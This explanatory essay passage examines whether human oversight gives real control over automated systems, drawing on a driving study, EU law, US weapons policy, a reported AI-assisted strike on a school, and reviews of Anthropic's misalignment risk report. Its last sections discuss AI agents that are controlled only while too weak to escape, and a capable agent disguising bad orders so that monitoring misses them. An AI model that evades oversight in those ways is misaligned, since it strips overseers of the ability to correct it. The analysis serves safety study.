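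Each person drove once manually, then eight times with automated steering. In four of the automated drives, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel (haptic shared control). In the other four, the automation steered until the driver pushed hard enough to take over (traded control). At some point in every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning and would have hit the motorcycle if the driver had done nothing. After each drive, people rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control" from 1 to 10.

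Drivers reacted faster under shared control and kept a longer time margin before a possible collision. But across the automated drives, slower reactions went with a stronger sense of control, the opposite of what was predicted. The narrowest time margin in a drive had no detectable relation to how much control the driver felt. The data supported only one of 15 predicted links between behaviour and feelings: drivers felt less understood by the car when they had to steer against it. The car followed a recorded path that took no account of the driver, so a well-tuned steering wheel was enough to make drivers feel understood.

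Complacency doesn't explain the slow reactions well, because shared control produced both faster reactions and a stronger sense of control. George and colleagues suggest that a driver who reacts late has to make a bigger correction, which may feel more like being in charge.

The drivers were a small, similar group from one university community, and the researchers had warned them that the automation might cause collisions. George and colleagues treat the results as preliminary evidence for their method, not as general findings about drivers. The results are still a reason to measure what a principal can change separately from how much control she feels she has. Someone who rescues an order at the last minute may feel more in control than a colleague who corrected the forecast the day before.

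### Preventing failures and finding them afterwards

Organisations often describe their safeguards without saying which failures the safeguards prevent and which they only detect. Manheim and Homewood reserve "control" for measures that prevent failures. They use "oversight" for governance and for review after the event, which may detect failures, repair the damage or give people a reason to avoid the next one. The program that blocks orders is control, while a monthly audit is oversight. An alarm that alerts the manager in time is also oversight, but it prevents harm only if she has some control to use, such as the switch.

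The boundary depends partly on how one describes the system. A factory line with an inspector at the end can be described as an automated process under outside oversight, or as a single process that includes a person. Manheim and Homewood leave that choice to management, but want the company to state what the inspector should achieve and how.

They also suggest a simple measure, the product of the rates of coverage, detection and remediation. If reviewers see 90% of the bad orders, recognise 80% of those, and can still cancel half of the ones they recognise, they prevent 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 36% of the bad purchases. A test that plants errors in the orders reviewers see measures only the detection rate, so a warehouse could do well on it and still end up with most of the unwanted fish.

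To grade whole organisations, Manheim and Homewood adapt a maturity model that Microsoft developed for responsible AI.

| Level | What the organisation does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Defines no risks, measures nothing and publishes nothing about its safeguards |
| 2 | Publicises safeguards based on a patchy view of the risks, and leaves key risks unaddressed |
| 3 | Matches risks to safeguards correctly and in public, but has no full process for monitoring all the important ones |
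| 4 | Documents risks, trade-offs and safeguards, but only for some stages of development or without continuous monitoring and planned reviews |
| 5 | Covers its own risks and those disclosed for similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks |

They advise treating any safeguards at level 1 as "safety-washing", or false reassurance. This is too harsh on a small firm. A wholesaler that publishes nothing would be at level 1 even if its manager passed every check described above. A company with excellent documents could still miss half the errors planted in its system. The levels mostly reflect whether an organisation has thought about its risks and lets outsiders examine its claims.

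Manheim and Homewood would not accept good documents as proof of control either. They argue that saying a human is in the loop does not show that a system is under meaningful supervision. The developer or deployer has to explain why the supervision method is sufficient for the particular risk, and for some risks no method is sufficient. Their template for this explanation includes the conditions a safeguard needs to work, the ways it can fail, and a plan for reviewing it. Planted errors and stop drills can test whether those conditions hold.

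### What the law asks

Laws often require a person in the process without specifying how much difference that person must make. Article 22 of the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, restricts certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that a clerk who approves everything without judgement can satisfy this wording. It compares the clerk to a gate, because no decision takes effect until the clerk clicks. An overseer is more like a switch, because the process runs without her but she can change or stop it. A company can therefore have a human in the loop without having any oversight, and it can have effective oversight from someone who doesn't approve individual decisions.

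Their argument concerns the wording of Article 22, but the authorities have read the article more strictly. European data-protection regulators said in 2018 that a company can't avoid it by fabricating human involvement. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring real control. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties cover uses such as screening job applicants, but probably not routine purchases such as ordering salmon.

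The Act as adopted in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. The postponement would not change what effective oversight involves.

Baum and Laux acknowledge that it is hard to say how much an overseer must reduce risk, because there is no agreed standard for "safe enough". Article 14 doesn't require planted errors or surprise drills, but a company that ran them would have much better evidence of compliance than a job description provides.

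US military policy avoids the word "control". Since 2012, Defense Department Directive 3000.09 has required autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and a 2023 revision kept the phrase. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) reports that US officials thought "control" might imply that a person must constantly direct the weapon. A US delegation argued that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment". It added that people can exercise judgment through automation.

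This is a sensible distinction, but the 2012 directive did little to show whether an operator could use her authority. Firlej and Taeihagh imagine a weapon that picks its target and gives the operator a very short time to veto the attack. The directive gave no specific guidance on when she should veto it. In cases of "urgent military operational need", which it didn't define, the directive also let senior officials waive its requirements for testing and for the operator to be able to intervene. Only the legal review of the weapon was compulsory in every case.

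### The targeting dispute in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 shows that outsiders can conclude little about control from the presence of a human. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system from the software company Palantir, helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

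Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

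Amodei's statement about the final decision concerns formal authority. It could be true even if the people who approved targets had no realistic chance of removing the school from the list. The speed of the campaign doesn't show whether they had that chance. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but 50 teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each. More time also wouldn't have helped reviewers who saw only the same outdated information as the software.

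The reported warnings matter more. If someone with good reason to think the building was a school said so in time, and the strike went ahead anyway, a relevant human reason failed to change the outcome. The software, the command structure or both could have failed.

The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. To judge whether control was real, outsiders would need to know how many proposed targets people rejected and why, how old the information about the school was, who received the warnings, and whether those people could still have stopped the strike. Without this information, Palantir's denial and the officials' accusations do not establish what role the AI played.

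### Control that rests on the agent's weakness

An agent may also be under control mainly because it isn't capable enough to escape. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reached a similar conclusion about Anthropic's models in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to safeguards or alignment training.

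Reviewers from the evaluation group METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any part of the review, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers say they didn't change their conclusions. That Anthropic allowed such criticism to appear is some evidence of good faith, but readers can't know whether it would have allowed a more alarming review.

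Relying on a machine's weakness is reasonable while the weakness lasts. A stair gate gives parents real control while their toddler can't open it, but it stops working when the child learns to use the latch. Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance that an AI agent attempts something catastrophic in a given year, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that an attempt succeeds. The yearly risk is 1 in 100,000. If a more capable version would succeed half the time, the risk rises to 1 in 200, even though its aims are no worse and every safeguard is still in place.

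A developer can keep this kind of control if it decides when the agent becomes more capable and can measure the change beforehand. Measuring the change is becoming harder. According to ai.rud.is, models already score near the top of Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research, so these tests can show that a model has reached a certain level but not how far it exceeds that level. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

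Warning thresholds help only if the developer notices when a model crosses them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic lists among its limitations that relevant capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

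A principal can prepare by asking which of her safeguards would still work against a much more capable agent. The bank's limit on the wholesaler's account probably would, as long as the agent couldn't break into the bank's systems. But the manager probably couldn't rely on spotting strange orders, because a more capable agent could make a bad order look ordinary.
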